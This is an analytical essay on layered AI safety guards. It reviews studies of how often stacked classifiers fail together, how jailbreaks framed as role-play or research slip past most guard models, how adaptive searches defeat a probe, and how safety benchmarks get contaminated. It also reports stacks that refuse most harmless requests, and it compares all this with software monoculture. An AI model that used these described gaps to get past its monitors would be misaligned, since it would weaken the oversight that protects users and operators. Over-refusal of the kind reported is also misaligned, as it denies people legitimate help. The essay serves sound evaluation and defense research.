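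An extra safeguard may add no protection. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested classifiers as alarms for changes in the inputs to a deployed system. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, and the best pair detected 48. Adding a third classifier did not increase the number detected, and each addition can raise the rate of false alarms.

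Alotaibi and Ahmed found a much higher rate of refusal for harmless requests. When they tested their seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard, which gave an estimate of 60% for the stack. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change the model's instructions or its input, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, chosen because models tend to refuse them, the stack refused 398.

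No hospital could use such a chatbot, but the figure is for an extreme design. The researchers had set the adjustable thresholds to block 1% of ordinary instructions, and the test requests resembled harmful ones much more closely. At its threshold, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the first set.

Luo and Han (2026) found in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that layered defenses can interfere much less with ordinary use. They tested 15 defenses against 19 attacks and dropped the combinations that did the most damage to ordinary answers. Their most secure stack reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It refused 7.6% and 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts, while the unprotected models refused none. A lighter stack of two guards refused 1.2% and reduced attack success by 90% and 85%.

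Their results also show how quickly the benefit of adding similar layers can shrink. In tests on two older models, Llama Guard reduced attack success by 67% on average and WildGuard by 71%. Together they reduced it by 84%, compared with the roughly 90% obtained by multiplying the shares that each let through. A third guard raised the reduction to 87%, and a fourth to 88%. Luo and Han chose attacks that succeeded against unprotected models, so attacks designed for a particular defense might do better against these stacks.

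### How far the Vicuna results apply

Alotaibi and Ahmed could not confirm their main comparison on Llama 2. The search succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviors, and the correlation between unprotected runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50. The results seemed to confirm those from Vicuna after two runs, but no longer did after the third. Item difficulty also explained less of the correlation, 34% instead of 71%.

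Grading added more uncertainty, because when one of the researchers relabeled a sample of answers, the labels matched the automated grader's on only 79% of those the grader had labeled consistently. Using the human labels where they existed lowered the 0.620 figure to 0.594 and left none of the 15 pairs above it. The main result therefore holds with either set of labels, but small differences between safeguards might not.

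The study covers only one stack, around two small, old models, and only single-message attacks, so it is too narrow to refute layering in general. Its correlations also cannot show that layers fail independently, because most of the safeguards did nothing against the first search. The more useful lesson for measurement is that a safeguard's strength and its overlap with another safeguard can both change with the attack and the underlying model.

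### Combining checks that read different things

Other studies give better evidence that some combinations are more independent than others. Yang, who tested checks on the actions of AI agents, converts joint failures into a number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = log(joint failure) / log(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the individual rates. Two safeguards that each miss 10% and jointly miss 5.5% are equivalent to 1.26 independent layers. If they jointly miss 1%, they are equivalent to two.

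When Yang counted actions referred to a person as misses, any two AI judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers. One judge combined with fixed text-matching rules was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1 layers. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were equivalent to only 1.26 layers.

A safeguard that fails independently of others can still be weak. The rules missed 53% of what they should have blocked on one set of actions outside the area they covered. Adding rules for that area reduced their overall miss rate by 20%, but all four judges had already caught every additional action the rules caught on that set. On another research team's test cases, which were hard for all the checks, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang also did not test an attacker who adapted to the checks, and anyone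 who knew the rules could word an action to avoid them.

Anthropic has found a similar advantage in combining different kinds of classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 follow-up to its earlier system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe that reads Claude's internal signals as it writes an answer. They compared the probe with two separate classifiers, one larger than the other, on about 7,000 exchanges from human attempts to break the safeguards. The larger classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also reduced attack success more than combining it with the smaller classifier.

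These results suggest that two safeguards can share training data and still complement each other if they examine different evidence. However, the hospital could not add such a probe to a closed model, because using one requires access to the model's internal signals. Probes that read these signals can also fail. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the middle-layer probe on Vicuna blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of those that the first search had adapted to it.

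Anthropic's system also avoids many refusals because the probe cannot block anything by itself. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, and the system blocks an exchange only if their combined score is high enough. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the original version. The weakness is that the second classifier never receives exchanges the probe scores as safe, so the probe has to be sensitive enough to pass on many harmless ones.

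People spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one serious weakness, but no single jailbreak obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is strong evidence for this combination of safeguards, although the test covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### A study of current frontier systems

Strong safeguards make joint failure harder to measure. In Luo and Han's trial runs, attacks on the most advanced commercial models almost never succeeded, which left too few failures to compare. Companies may also tighten the filters on accounts that repeatedly break their rules, so a system can change while researchers are testing it.

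Outside researchers would therefore need the developer to keep settings stable, let them switch off each layer separately, and give them every layer's verdict on every prompt. This would have to include prompts that an earlier layer had blocked, because otherwise the researchers could not tell whether a later layer would have caught them too.

Testing whether layers fail independently also requires many prompts. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of harmful prompts. Out of 10,000 harmful prompts, both would miss about 1 if their failures were independent and about 50 if the correlation were 0.5. Researchers could detect a correlation that strong with a few thousand varied prompts, but they would need far more to show that two layers are nearly independent. The 560 harmful actions in Yang's study were too few to establish independence even for the rules and judges, whose correlation was close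 to zero.

Comparing classifiers' scores, as Anthropic did, makes better use of the data than counting joint failures, because a classifier scores even the prompts it blocks. But two classifiers can agree on which prompts are most dangerous and still miss different prompts, so comparing scores cannot fully replace counting joint failures.

The researchers would also have to repeat each automated search with and without safeguards, use more than one kind of search, and include people who adapt their attempts to the whole stack. They would need to run the stack on ordinary requests too, such as patients' questions about controlled drugs, to measure how many legitimate requests it refuses.

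## Whether the field has overfitted to a few safety benchmarks

Most published tests of safeguards use public prompts, which developers can study before they release a guard. A guard is overfitted to a test when its score depends more on features of that test than on its ability to judge other inputs. If many guards are overfitted to the same few benchmarks, the hospital and the bank could each choose a guard with excellent scores and share a weakness that the benchmarks don't measure.

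Guards often perform much worse on unfamiliar prompts, but it is harder to establish why, and harder still to show that guards from different developers share the problem.

### Four ways to raise a score without raising safety

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. Suppose a guard catches 60% of the harmful prompts it has never seen and all of those it trained on. If half of a test's harmful prompts were in its training data, it will catch 80% of them. Contamination can raise many guards' scores at once, because their developers use the same public collections. For example, Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists a copy of XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, among the detector's training data.

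Choosing the version of a model that scores best on a benchmark can inflate the published score, even if no test item enters the training data. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a guard, and each would judge 80% of all possible prompts correctly. On a test of 200 prompts, luck alone will spread their scores over several points. If luck affects each version separately, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average. Protect AI tried more than 20 configurations of its detector, which is normal practice. But if every developer uses the same benchmark to choose its best version, all their published scores on it will be somewhat too high.

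Researchers also build new benchmarks from old ones. A guard that scored well on the old benchmark because of contamination or selection will also score well on the new one, and buyers may mistake the second score for independent confirmation.

The fourth mechanism is a shared automated judge. If many developers train models to score well with the same judge, the models may learn to exploit its errors. For example, WildGuard often misjudges harmful responses when a refusal is added to them, so a chatbot it evaluates could get a better safety score by apologizing before helping a forger.

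### Ten guards on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most presented a harmful request as part of a plausible task, such as a security test or a thesis.

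Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on public prompts and only 33.8% on new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B dropped only 6.5 points. Young concluded that benchmark scores may be misleading because of contamination, and that buyers should judge guards mainly by how well they handle new prompts.

However, the two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which was about 38% in the public set and 7% in the new one. A guard that passes almost everything will therefore do much better on the public set, even if it has never encountered any of the prompts. The last two columns of the table correct for this by estimating the share of harmful prompts that each guard blocked, assuming that it passed harmless prompts at the same rate in both sets. Young gives separate results for nine of the ten guards.

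| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts blocked, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts blocked, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
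| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, the gap shrinks from 26 points to about 3, so nearly all of it came from the mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard's gap grows slightly.

The small gap for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B is also weak evidence of reliability, because the guard did poorly on both old and new prompts. It blocked only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and misjudged 34% of the harmless ones. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of judging it.

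### Unseen or just harder

The new prompts were subtler as well as unseen. Averaged over the ten guards, error rates were 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench's direct requests, 77% on new requests framed as research, and 97% on those framed as business. Older jailbreaks had error rates of 55% to 57%, even though many had been public since 2022 or 2023. The gap between the direct requests and the older jailbreaks, both public, is about as large as most of the gaps between public and new prompts, so difficulty alone could produce gaps of that size.

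Some of the new prompts are not clearly dangerous. In one, a customer requests a late refund because their grandmother has died. The labelers agreed closely with one another, but a guard designed to detect dangerous content could reasonably let this prompt through. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favor styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed, and that the study cannot prove contamination.

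Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B had similar false-alarm rates, between 8% and 12%. Qwen3Guard scored best of the three on public harmful prompts but worst on new ones. Difficulty does not easily explain this change, because harder prompts should lower all three scores without reversing their order. Part of Qwen3Guard's lead therefore seems specific to the public prompts, though its developers may have drawn the line between harmful and harmless in a different place.

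### The prompts that most guards missed

At least seven of the ten guards misjudged each of 291 prompts, most of which were role-play jailbreaks or requests framed as research. If the guards' errors had been independent, their error rates would have produced only about 140 such prompts.

Contamination cannot explain most of these shared failures. There were only 145 new prompts, so at least 146 of the 291 were public, and training on a correctly labeled prompt should make it easier to recognize. Differences in prompt difficulty probably explain part of the excess. Similarities between related models may also explain part of it, because the ten guards include three versions of Llama Guard, two of ShieldGemma and two of Granite Guardian.

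### A detector that fell from 1.000 to 0.000

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reported an even larger drop. Protect AI's detector had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study, but 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues took this as evidence that the detector had memorized public attacks and could not generalize to later ones.

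But Protect AI built the detector to find prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions, and JailbreakBench does not test for those. Half of the JailbreakBench prompts are plain harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email, and the other half are harmless requests on the same topics. Protect AI warns in the model card that the detector "does not detect jailbreak attacks". An F1 score of 0 means that the detector flagged none of the harmful requests, which it was not built to detect.

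*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found the same pattern with other data. The detector caught none of the plain harmful requests from two benchmarks, but it caught 74% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a secret password. It also caught only 8% of injections hidden in material such as emails, a serious weakness because catching these is much closer to its intended task.

The score of zero is doubtful. Neves and colleagues describe it as the best F1 score at any threshold, but a threshold low enough to flag every prompt would score 0.667 on a test where half the prompts are harmful. Their detector, GuardNet, scored 0.714, only slightly better than flagging every prompt.

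GuardNet is a clearer example of selection. Its F1 score on the 50 prompts rose from 0.77 to 0.92 when the team raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65. The score fell to 0.714 on JailbreakBench, partly because of that tuning and probably also because the task changed. The team warns that tuning a threshold on the final test gives overly optimistic results.

Protect AI's prompt injection detector was 99.93% accurate on the company's evaluation set and 95.25% accurate on 20,000 prompts from datasets that the company had not used for training. On another public test, it caught only 37% of the injections. astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* describes a version that its developer trained further on the dataset used in that test, "for improved recall on this benchmark". The new version caught 82%, but this gain does not show that it would do better on injections from elsewhere.

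### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin's main experiment gives better evidence of overfitting because it tests the same classifier design on familiar and unfamiliar sources. The classifiers learned to separate attacks from harmless prompts using a language model's internal signals. The data came from 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts.

Fomin measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Fomin then left one dataset out of training, tested the classifier on it, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

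No attack appeared in more than one dataset, so copied attacks cannot have inflated the results on the held-out datasets. The classifiers had probably learned what each source looks like. Most datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the source was often enough to give the right answer. Another classifier, using the same internal signals, could identify a prompt's source 89% of the time. Fomin does not claim to have proved that such shortcuts cause the drop on held-out datasets, since removing the ones identified made almost no difference. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

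A developer who holds out some prompts from each dataset for testing may therefore still overestimate how well a guard generalizes. On the official test portions of six datasets, the AUC was 0.997, as high as in the ordinary test. A held-out test is much more informative if its prompts come from a source not used in training. Even that test uses a fixed set of prompts, whereas attackers adapt theirs. Fomin's classifiers were also simpler than most guard models, so those models may generalize better or worse.

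### New benchmarks made from old prompts

The same experiment shows that scores on related benchmarks are not independent, because training on one can prepare a classifier for another. AdvBench and HarmBench are two well-known collections of harmful requests. When Fomin left them out of training one at a time, the classifiers caught 71% of the requests in the missing collection. When both were left out, the figure fell to 45%.

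Many benchmarks are more closely related than these. JailbreakBench attributes 18% of its harmful behaviors to AdvBench and 27% to HarmBench and a related competition. *UnifiedBench* (Sá, Senna and colleagues) then combined all three under one set of categories. Of its 810 prompts, 520 come from AdvBench and only 10 are new. Reuse makes sense for that purpose, but a good score on UnifiedBench adds little evidence beyond a good score on AdvBench.

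Harsh and colleagues built their comparison of 14 guards entirely from four existing datasets. The table shows how much each dataset contributed and how well the five best guards did on it.

| Source | Items | Share of the benchmark | Harmful items caught by the top five guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 67,521 | 85.1% | 62% to 80% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 14.6% | 86% to 95% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 0.2% | 55% to 100% |
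| HarmBench | 103 | 0.1% | 99% to 100% |

The overall ranking depends mostly on one dataset from 2020, although the total of 79,331 items makes the test look broad. The leading guards catch nearly everything in HarmBench, so it can no longer separate them. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released BeaverTails to support research on making models safer, and developers have since trained guards on it, so results on it may be contaminated. Harsh and colleagues do not list overlap with the guards' training data among their limitations.

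Reusing old datasets made the benchmark less informative about new kinds of harm, but it did not produce uniformly high scores. As a group, the top guards scored lowest on the oldest dataset.

### One judge for everyone

RealToxicityPrompts also made the ranking depend on a single automated judge, Perspective, which scores text for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues set the cut-off for harmful text at 0.5. A cut-off of 0.3 would label 91% of the whole benchmark harmful, compared with only 24% at 0.7. The top three guards are the same at either of these cut-offs, but PoliteGuard, a classifier that detects rudeness, ranks fourth at 0.3 and tenth at 0.7.

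Even the instructions given to a judge model can change the results. Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B to detect injections hidden in other text, using four versions of the instructions. It caught 11% of them with one version and 93% with another, while the false alarm rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. Two laboratories that report using this model as a judge could therefore be applying very different standards.

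Human checks can catch some of a judge's errors. Sá and colleagues used the smallest Llama Guard 3 as a judge alongside human reviewers. Researchers can also publish the models' answers so that others can regrade them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* page provides models' answers to jailbreaks and keeps the verdicts of different judges separate. It also marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the limit to show much further progress.

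### Safetywashing

Safety scores can also rise across the field because models become generally more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper *Safetywashing* after the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety. They combined models' results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into one capability score, using the first principal component. They then checked how closely models' rankings on each safety benchmark matched their rankings on capability.

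Among chat models, the correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could improve on these "alignment" benchmarks just by training a larger model.

This differs from overfitting because the models really have improved at something. The two benchmarks also measure whether people like a model's answers, so the results do not show that tests of harmful requests have the same flaw. Size, at least, is a poor predictor of how well a guard performs. Harsh and colleagues found almost no relationship between size and the share of harm a guard caught, and in Young's test the smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 beat the larger ones.

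### What public benchmarks make possible

Outsiders could find many of these problems only because the tests were public. Fomin needed 18 open datasets to measure the effect of leaving one out. Sá and colleagues could trace the overlap because JailbreakBench records where each behavior came from. They presented their work at a Brazilian workshop for undergraduate research, where few participants could have paid for a large private test. Young withheld the detailed attack prompts to prevent misuse, so other researchers cannot run all 145 prompts on newer guards or check every label.

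A regularly updated test is a possible compromise, because its owner can publish old questions while keeping new ones out of training data. LiveBench, a test of general ability, uses questions from recent sources and updates them monthly. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) still described systematic safety tests of this kind as future work. Their designers would have to keep the difficulty steady, or a fall in scores could simply mean that the latest questions were harder.

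### A result that would show overfitting across the field

Researchers could separate novelty from difficulty by writing new prompts in the same way as an existing benchmark, with the same categories, style and labeling rules. They would then test guards released before the benchmark as well as guards released after it. The earlier guards' developers could not have used the benchmark, so any gap in those guards' scores would show how much harder the new prompts are. The measure of overfitting would be:

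excess gap = (public score − new score for later guards) − (public score − new score for earlier guards)

Suppose the earlier guards catch 60% of the public prompts and 58% of the new ones, while the later guards catch 90% and 65%. The gap between public and new prompts grows from 2 points to 25, an excess of 23 points. If the excess came from one developer's guards, the problem would be limited to that developer. A similar excess in most later guards, from developers who work separately, would be evidence of overfitting across the field.

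Young's results are less uniform. The estimated gaps on harmful prompts range from about 2 to 61 points, although the scores of guards that blocked few public prompts could not drop by much.

Further tests could identify the cause. If small wording changes that preserve meaning and difficulty lower the scores, the guards have probably memorized the public prompts. If human graders reach different results from the automated judge, the judge is part of the problem. Researchers would also need to compare which new prompts each guard misses, because guards with equal gaps can miss different prompts.

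## What the software monoculture debate showed

Computer security experts had a similar argument about Microsoft Windows in 2003. Two decades of attacks, repairs and outages have since tested both sides' claims.

### The case against Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Windows endangered whole societies because nearly every computer had the same flaws. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of US consumer sales in 2002. The report's seven authors included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, and its publisher was a trade group that had long criticized Microsoft.

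The paper's main concern was cascade failure, in which each infected computer attacks others. Backup computers protect against random breakdowns, but they don't help against a cascade if they have the same flaw as the computers they replace.

Critics of the software monoculture drew their main evidence from worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers. Nimda and Slammer both spread very fast, and Nimda could get in through any of five flaws. The computers they targeted were so alike that neither worm's code had to allow for many differences between them.

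Slammer also showed how a shared repair can fail. The patch had been available for six months when the worm struck, but many users had not installed it. Geer and colleagues blamed the number of patches, which had reached 39 by mid-September 2003, and the fact that critical services could not risk installing untested ones.

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* proposed that governments make Microsoft publish the technical details that competitors needed to build compatible products. It also proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. Under that limit, one flaw could still expose half of an industry's computers.

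Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of @stake, a security company that worked for Microsoft. @stake said his last day was Tuesday, the day before the report came out (Fisher, 2003, *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*). But Geer had introduced himself as an @stake employee on a call with reporters that Wednesday. Both companies denied that Microsoft had influenced the decision. Geer also told Fisher (2003, *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*) that he had asked nine academics to sign the report and all had declined. If experts depend on a dominant supplier for income, its products may get less independent criticism than their popularity suggests.

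### The cost of a second system

Critics replied that diversity gives defenders more work. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that a company with two operating systems must watch for flaws in both. The analyst Michael Gartenberg made the same argument in Olavsrud (2003), *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, and noted that 16 of the previous year's 29 major security advisories involved Linux or other open-source products. In Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, Dave Aucsmith compared companies to airlines, which buy few types of aircraft to save money even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet.

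Others doubted that enough variety was available. Bradner (2004) accepted that if an organization used ten unrelated operating systems, a single flaw would threaten only about a tenth of it. But he could think of no more than three realistic choices for desktop computers. Different systems also have to use the same protocols to communicate. An @stake researcher noted that flaws in TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, affected every computer online, and nobody had proposed removing TCP/IP.

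A formula from Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, written in 2005, helps compare these arguments. It assumes that one infected computer is enough to infect the whole company:

chance of a company-wide infection = 1 − (1 − x)ʸ

Here y is the number of computers and x is the chance that a given computer gets infected from outside. In a company with 5,000 computers, the result reaches 50% when x is only about 1 in 7,200.

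Suppose the company splits its computers equally between two operating systems, and infections cannot cross from one to the other. If x stays the same, the chance that at least one half goes down is still 50%, but the chance that both do is only about 9%. If the staff are less skilled at protecting the second system, x rises for that half, and an outbreak becomes more likely. Diversity therefore helps a company that can keep working with half its computers, but not one that loses everything if an attacker steals a file from any of them.

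### What Schneier and Ranum concluded later

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) found three flaws in the argument he had helped make. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and antivirus software (though antivirus companies sometimes copied one another's detections). The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets. Second, the argument understated the drawbacks of diversity, since experts can protect one system better than less skilled staff can protect two. Third, two or three products provide very little diversity, and a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

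Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to invest in protecting the systems people already had.

Marcus Ranum, who had opposed the 2003 report, wrote the other half of the same exchange. According to Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010), he argued that attackers had broken into systems every week for 15 years and the internet had kept working. Securosis agreed with his conclusion for different reasons, arguing that companies had become good at recovering from attacks and that unrelated programs often contained the same types of mistake.

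eWeek's *Theres More than One Monoculture* had made a similar point about the Morris worm of 1988, which it blamed on carelessness common to programmers, administrators and users. This resembles the view that AI models fail alike for reasons deeper than their safety tools. If developers share a bad habit, buying from several of them won't remove it.

### The Air Force's standard desktop

In 2007, the US Air Force was planning to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop on the risks. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) divided attacks into three types, each affected differently by uniform software.

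| Type of attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniform software |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a computer | Helps defenders, because experts can prepare one safe setup for everyone |
| Technology | Errors in a program | Helps attackers, because the same error is everywhere |
| Trust | Computers that trust others on their network | Helps defenders, because there are fewer different ways in |

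The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead, because configuration mistakes were probably the most common weakness. It also predicted that once those mistakes were gone, attackers would turn to errors in the programs themselves, so the Air Force would need defenses against those attacks too. The participants had no data on how common each type of attack was. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concluded that a monoculture is a sensible defense if software automatically makes each copy slightly different.

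Running many copies of the same program can also help defend against attacks. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposed having copies of a program monitor for attacks and alert the other copies when they detect one.

### Counting shared flaws

Few people in the 2003 debate had measured how many flaws different systems share. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) counted shared flaws among 11 server operating systems, using 2,270 flaws published from 1994 to 2011.

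| Pair of systems | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 495 | 560 | 265 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 | 279 | 57 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 426 | 495 | 10 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 444 | 560 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 | 334 | 0 |

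Operating systems from different families shared very few flaws, which supports the case for diversity. A newer version of the same system gave much less protection, since 84% of the flaws in Windows 2008 were also in Windows 2003.

*CyberInsecurity* also argued from the size of Microsoft's code that the company's products should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as other operating systems. The counts do not support this claim. Windows 2000 had only slightly more published flaws than Red Hat or Solaris, although published flaws are an imperfect measure of all the flaws in a system.

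The point about shared protocols also holds up. Garcia and colleagues looked separately at servers that ran no extra applications and that an attacker could reach only over a network. On these servers, seven flaws affected four or more operating systems, and three of those flaws were in the network protocol TCP. One of the three affected six systems. All three could disrupt a service but did not let an attacker read or change its data.

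Results for other systems vary. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018) divided the number of flaws two products shared by their total number of flaws. The result was 20.8% for versions of Ubuntu and Debian, and 8.1% for Mac OS X 10.5 and Windows 7. The same calculation gives about 0.2% for Red Hat and Windows 2003.

In *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Han, Gao and Deng studied application flaws published in 2007. Of 410 flaws that affected more than one product, only 29 affected products that do the same job. The researchers found attack code for all the affected products in 20 of those 29 cases, and in 14 of the 20 the same code worked on every product. They also found that an application usually has the same flaw on every operating system it runs on, though the attack code often differs. A company that changes its operating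 system but keeps its applications may therefore keep many of its flaws. Similarly, a bank that changes its language model but keeps its guard model keeps the guard's blind spots.

Counts of shared flaws do not show how many attacks software diversity would prevent. Coffman and Gearhart (2019) warned that diversity is no cure-all because its effectiveness is hard to measure reliably. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) modeled the benefit for a whole network, but assumed for simplicity that different versions of a program are independent.

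### Identical programs with different memory layouts

Artificial diversity gives users some of the benefits of variety without making them learn or maintain several products. The most common form is memory randomization. Many attacks force a program to jump to a particular place in memory, so they work only if the attacker knows what is stored there. Randomization puts the program's parts in different places on each computer. The program still works normally for users, but an attack that relies on a fixed location usually makes it crash.

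Suppose an attack works on only one of 256 possible layouts. If a worm tries the attack once on each of 100,000 computers, it will take over about 390 and may crash most of the others. Randomization would prevent more than 99% of the takeovers, but a hospital whose computers had all crashed would still have an emergency. The Air Force workshop gave the same warning, since Air Force computers had to keep working in combat.

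Microsoft built randomization into Windows Vista, and other major operating systems now use it too. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer felt "total vindication" at Microsoft's direction, although Windows was as dominant as ever.

Layout randomization has made many attacks harder, but it depends on keeping the layout secret. *N-Variant Systems* notes that researchers had defeated several forms of randomization remotely, and that attackers can also learn the secret from insiders or indirect clues. The paper proposes running several variants of a program together in a way that needs no secret. Randomization also does not protect against a weak password or a program that carries out a harmful instruction as designed.

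### Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL did not check the stated length of one type of message, so anyone could make a server send back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory at a time, which might include passwords or secret keys. Randomizing the layout of memory helped little, because the attacker did not need to know where anything was stored.

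The flaw had been in released versions for about two years. Anyone could read the code, but OpenSSL had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its popularity had not brought enough careful reviewers. A popular guard model could also have too few careful reviewers, especially for languages that few of its testers read.

Sharing also made the repair easier. OpenSSL's developers released a fix the day the flaw was disclosed, and every site could use it, though site owners still had to install it and replace any keys that might have leaked. Large technology companies then pledged millions of dollars to support OpenSSL and other neglected projects. If every site had written its own encryption software, there might have been thousands of separate flaws, and most of the programs would have had even fewer reviewers than OpenSSL.

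Software diversity also limited the damage. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that about 17% of encrypted web servers were vulnerable. Many of the others ran different software, including Microsoft's.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows. The update was for Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of attack, and it made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the error, and the company had not tried the update on a small group of customers first.

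CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. Hospitals postponed appointments, and Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights. Aucsmith had used airlines to explain why companies standardize, but the outage showed that standardization can also leave them exposed to a single faulty update.

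The 8.5 million computers that crashed were less than 1% of all Windows computers. The Storm worm had also infected less than 1% of its possible targets, which Schneier had found somewhat reassuring. CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals, so a tool's share of all computers is a poor measure of the harm its failure could do. Download counts for guard models are a poor measure for the same reason. Mac and Linux computers running Falcon did not crash, so organizations with a mix of systems still had some working computers.

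A provider that hosts a guard model could cause a similar outage. If an update made the guard flag every message, the hospital's and the bank's chatbots would both stop answering. If the update made the guard pass every message, both would lose a safeguard, and people might take much longer to notice.

### Where AI safeguards differ

A gap discovered in a shared guard model can expose every organization that uses it, but the failure doesn't spread on its own as a worm does. A forger who finds the gap at a hospital still has to send a request to a bank that uses the same guard.

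The objection that two systems have the flaws of both also applies differently to guards, depending on how they are arranged. A company with two operating systems gives attackers two ways in, because taking over either kind of computer may be enough. If the hospital puts two guards in a row, the objection doesn't apply, because a harmful request must get past both. It does apply if the hospital runs two separate chatbots with different guards and a forger can choose between them.

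The low overlap between operating systems' flaws is a poor predictor of the overlap between guards' errors. Red Hat and Windows 2003 shared only two flaws, but most of the guards in Young's test misjudged many of the same prompts. Programmers at different companies rarely make the same mistake in the same line of code, whereas guards from different companies learn from similar text and often from the same safety datasets.

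Memory randomization has no close equivalent for guard models either. Moving a guard's weights around in memory would not change its verdicts. A jailbreak works through the meaning or wording of a message, and every copy of the guard processes the message the same way. The Air Force workshop noted a similar limit in ordinary software, where randomization could not stop attacks that exploit behavior required by a shared standard. Developers could train each copy differently, but the copies would then give different verdicts on some harmless requests, and all of them might still miss attacks in transliterated Telugu.

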